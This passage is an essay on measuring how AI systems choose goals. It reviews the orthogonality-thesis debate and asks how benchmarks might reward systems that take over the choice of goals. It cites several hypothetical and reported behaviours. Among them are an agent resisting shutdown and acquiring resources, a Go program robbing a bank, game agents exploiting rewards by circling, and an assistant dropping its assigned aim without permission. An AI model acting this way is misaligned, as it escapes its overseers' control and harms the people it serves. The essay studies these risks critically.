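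Psychologists give a different reason for linking goals to intelligence. *In praise of folly* (Chu, Tenenbaum and Schulz, 2024) points out that people often pursue odd goals with no obvious use, and suggests that even foolish or unachievable ones help people think. A goal gives a person something to check plans and guesses against, which can lead to ideas beyond what they already know. Other people can then use those ideas without sharing the goal. For example, alchemists never turned lead into gold, but chemists kept using their distilling equipment.

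People stick to goals for longer than seems sensible. In *The adaptive value of stubborn goals*, Holton, Niv and O'Reilly argue that this can be useful because it saves mental effort, protects a plan from distractions and keeps people going when rewards are far off. A test that always rewarded switching to the best available goal could therefore penalise a habit that helps people in the long run.

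These findings support measuring how systems choose goals, but they don't show that a capability score needs a separate component for that choice. If foolish goals make someone a better thinker, the improvement should show up later on tasks that somebody else sets. The agents on the simulated island benefited from unassigned activity in this way.

### Does the argument for AI risk use "intelligence" in two senses?

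The same dispute matters for AI safety. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reconstruct the standard argument that AI could cause human extinction as follows:

- Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
- Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
- Therefore, superintelligent AI poses an existential risk for humanity.

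They accept each premise on its own but think the argument is invalid because "intelligence" changes its meaning between them. The claim about control concerns general intelligence, something like human intelligence but more of it. People can reflect on their goals, so a system that far exceeds people in nearly every domain should be able to as well. The claim about goals concerns instrumental intelligence, which is skill at reaching whatever goal one has.

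Müller and Cannon then try using a single meaning throughout. With general intelligence, they doubt the claim about goals, because a system able to reflect on its goals might revise the bad ones, as people sometimes do. With instrumental intelligence, they doubt that the system would be so dangerous. AlphaGo is skilled but threatens nobody, because it considers only moves on the board. To become a threat, a Go program would have to think more widely and realise, for example, that it can't win if someone turns it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent. But they ask why a program that can realise all that wouldn't also realise that some things matter more than winning at Go.

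Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to follow orders, with an army general, who has to keep working out which problem needs solving. They also consider two claims that might repair the argument. One is that no goal is better than any other, so there is nothing to reflect on. The other is that a system could see what is right without being motivated to do it. They reply that both claims are substantial and that each would need its own defence.

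### The replies

In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) argues that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. For example, an AI system whose final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible may well consider whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal, but its only standard for "better" is the number of paperclips. Switching goals would normally mean fewer paperclips, so the system keeps its goal.

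Häggström imagines one exception, in which a more powerful AI can read the paperclip maker's source code and orders it to adopt ecosystem preservation as its goal. If it refuses, the stronger AI will destroy it and every paperclip it can find. If it agrees, the stronger AI will build and maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips. The paperclip maker would then change its final goal because doing so would lead to more paperclips.

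Häggström thinks the Go program could certainly consider whether killing all humans has "negative utility, everything else being equal". But if utility means games won, and the number of games won is among the things held equal, then killing all humans leaves utility unchanged and the statement is false. Greater intelligence doesn't make anyone more likely to accept a false statement, such as that the moon is made of green cheese.

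Häggström admits that this reply would fail if objective moral truths exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and learning them compels the agent to act on them. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He is sceptical of it but thinks it deserves some probability, which would lower the risk from AI without removing it. He also concedes that his reply is slightly circular, because it assumes that stable final goals such as making paperclips are possible.

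Dung addresses this combination of views in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* Both views have support among specialists in the nature of morality. In a 2020 survey, about 65% of them accepted or leaned towards objective moral truths, and about 41% accepted or leaned towards moral internalism. In its strong form, internalism holds that anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something has some motivation to do it. But Dung argues that this is a claim about what counts as a sincere moral judgement. A strong internalist can accept that a professor might write excellent ethics papers and feel no pull to behave well, but would deny that the professor was making genuine moral judgements. Similarly, if a superintelligence said that killing is wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips, internalism would imply that it didn't really mean what it said, which Dung remarks "is not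 comforting".

Dung also cites evidence from reinforcement learning, where engineers can train a system to become very good at collecting almost any reward, including pointless ones. Some programs that play video games have learned to move in circles forever because that earned points. Dung acknowledges that it remains an open question whether engineers could use just any reward to train a system with a wide range of real-world abilities. He discusses the philosopher Peter Railton's suggestion that learning to respond to moral considerations and learning to respond to other features of the world may depend on each other, which would make a brilliant but amoral system harder to build.

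If Railton is right, bad goals are less likely in a very capable system but still possible. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* criticizes people who defend the modest claim that intelligence and bad goals can go together, then write as if they had shown that this is likely, which it says happens often. The criticism is fair, because Bostrom's thesis is about what is possible, and estimating the risk requires further evidence about how developers build and train AI systems.

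Müller and Cannon's argument fails because a system may be able to reflect on its goals but have no motive to change them. Their own comparison to an army general supports this. The general may decide to lose a battle to win the war, which changes a subgoal, but can think as widely as the job requires without ever asking whether the war is worth winning.

But they are right that a system at least as good as people in nearly every domain would also be good at reasoning about goals. A measure of general intelligence that leaves this out is incomplete, and the orthogonality thesis is no reason to leave it out. If the thesis is true, though, an evaluator can infer very little about a system's own goals from a high score for judging goals. A system could rank a list of charities exactly as its users would after careful thought, even if its only goal were to make paperclips.

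### Subgoals, interpretations and final goals

Much of the disagreement disappears once the kind of choice is specified. Suppose a town library asks an AI system to bring in more teenagers. If the system decides whether to start with a homework club or longer opening hours, it is choosing a subgoal, and there is a fact about which option would attract more teenagers. Bostrom expects intelligent agents to change their subgoals routinely as they learn, and Hume thought people stop wanting a means as soon as they find out it won't work. Nobody in the dispute denies that choosing subgoals well takes intelligence, so it should count towards a capability score, judged by how well the subgoals serve the library's aim.

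The system also has to interpret the request, for example by deciding whether a teenager who comes in only to charge a phone counts. This is specification in Richardson's sense, because the librarians may not have decided yet, and the best answer depends on what else they want from the library. Interpreting well includes knowing when to ask the librarians first. Evaluators can test the system's interpretation by asking the librarians afterwards whether they accept it.

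The system might instead conclude that lonely pensioners need the library more than teenagers do, and start working for them. Making a good case for the pensioners is an ability, which a library that wanted advice about its aims would value, but dropping the teenagers without permission is a propensity, and more of it isn't better. An evaluator who scored only the quality of the new goal would confuse the ability with the propensity.

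The boundaries between kinds of goals aren't always sharp. Garver describes a person who at first values courageous deeds as a means to national security and, after reflection, comes to value them for their own sake, so a subgoal becomes a final goal. An outside observer may also be unable to tell which kind of goal a system is pursuing, just as nobody could tell whether the mouse wanted the cheese or only to stop being hungry.

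Subgoals can be dangerous even when a person has chosen the final goal. Bostrom argues that almost any final goal gives an intelligent agent reasons to keep itself running, prevent changes to its goals and acquire resources. In the Go example, people choose the goal of winning, and the system comes up with the bank robbery. A test that counted only how far each subgoal advanced the final goal might give the robbery full marks. A score for choosing subgoals therefore has to count the harm they do to everyone else.

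### What developers would train for

Developers train their models to do well on published tests, so a score for choosing goals would both describe current systems and affect how future ones behave. The effect could depend on details such as how the test scores a model's questions to the user.

Suppose a test has ten jobs, each with two possible priorities. In six, the files make the right priority clear. In the other four, it depends on something only the user knows. One system gets the six clear cases right and asks the user about the rest. Another also gets the six right but guesses on the other four, getting two right.

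| Scoring rule | System that asks | System that guesses |
|---|---|---|
| One point for each right choice, nothing for asking | 6 | 8 |
| The same, but minus one point for each wrong choice | 6 | 6 |
| One point for each right choice, and one for asking when only the user knows | 10 | 8 |

Under the simplest scoring rule, a developer who wants a higher score should train the system to stop asking. Subtracting a point for mistakes only makes asking and not asking score the same. Asking scores higher when the test counts it as correct in the cases where it is, but then the test's designers have to know which cases those are.

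Even under a careful rule, a model that spends much of its training choosing among goals could keep doing so when the user has already chosen one. A developer could test for this by training one copy of a model on goal-choice tasks and another on the same tasks with the goals assigned, then giving both copies ordinary requests and counting how often each one changes the goal. Without that comparison, a rising score would be hard to interpret, since it could reflect better judgement or just a greater readiness to take over the choice of goal.

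This risk is a reason to be careful about publishing a single number, but it doesn't justify leaving the subject unmeasured, because ordinary benchmarks shape training too. A test that rewards only finished work teaches a system to press ahead with its own guess about what the user wanted, and nobody looking at the score would notice.

### How much should AI systems decide?

Some researchers would rather developers didn't go far in this direction. *Fully autonomous AI agents should not be developed*, a 2025 paper by Margaret Mitchell and three co-authors, argues that the risks to people grow as users hand more control to a system. The paper describes levels of autonomy, from programs in which a model's output has no effect on what the program does next to agents that can write and run new code on their own. It opposes developing the top level and favours systems over which people keep some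 control. If the paper is right, a public ranking that rewarded independent choice would encourage companies to build systems that put people at greater risk.

OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave, also gives people the final say. The October 2026 version makes faithfulness to human intent its foundation and treats instructions as usually the clearest sign of what people value. A model that gave up on the teenagers to help the pensioners would violate it. But faithfulness also takes judgement, because instructions don't cover every case. A model that can't work out whether phone-charging teenagers count, or which of two tasks its user would want first, will serve that user badly even if it is obedient.

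Systems that work for hours without supervision already make many choices about goals. The research agents that received their questions from people still decided which hypotheses to drop. When models were told to see what needed doing in the public-service files, one usually started work on a problem and most of the others hardly ever did. A public office choosing between those models would want to know this, whether it prefers an assistant that acts or one that waits. If evaluations left out the choice of goals, systems would still make that choice, and people would find out how only after deploying them.

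Even if Richardson is right that reason can examine people's final goals, there is good reason to leave those goals to people rather than to a system. Garver notes that denying that reason can do this has sometimes served a practical purpose. In his account, John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick wanted to protect people from having to defend their ends in public, because they feared such demands would discourage people from trying different ways of living. Likewise, a person who asks for help cataloguing 4,000 beer mats shouldn't have to persuade an assistant that the project is worthwhile.

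A profile could express all of this in a way that a single capability score can't. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, also from 2025, Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel describe agents along four dimensions: autonomy, efficacy (how much an agent can affect its surroundings), goal complexity and generality. Goal complexity is how complicated a goal the agent can form or pursue, including by breaking a large goal into smaller ones. With separate dimensions, a more autonomous system doesn't automatically look like a better one.

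A high rating for goal complexity wouldn't show whether an agent's goals are worthwhile, or who chose them. A self-driving taxi makes nearly every decision on the way to the airport, but the passenger chooses the destination. A more useful profile would also record how well the system chooses subgoals for an aim that somebody else has set, and how often it replaces that aim with one of its own. A higher number is better for the first measure, at least if the score accounts for harm to others, but most passengers would want the second to be very close to zero.
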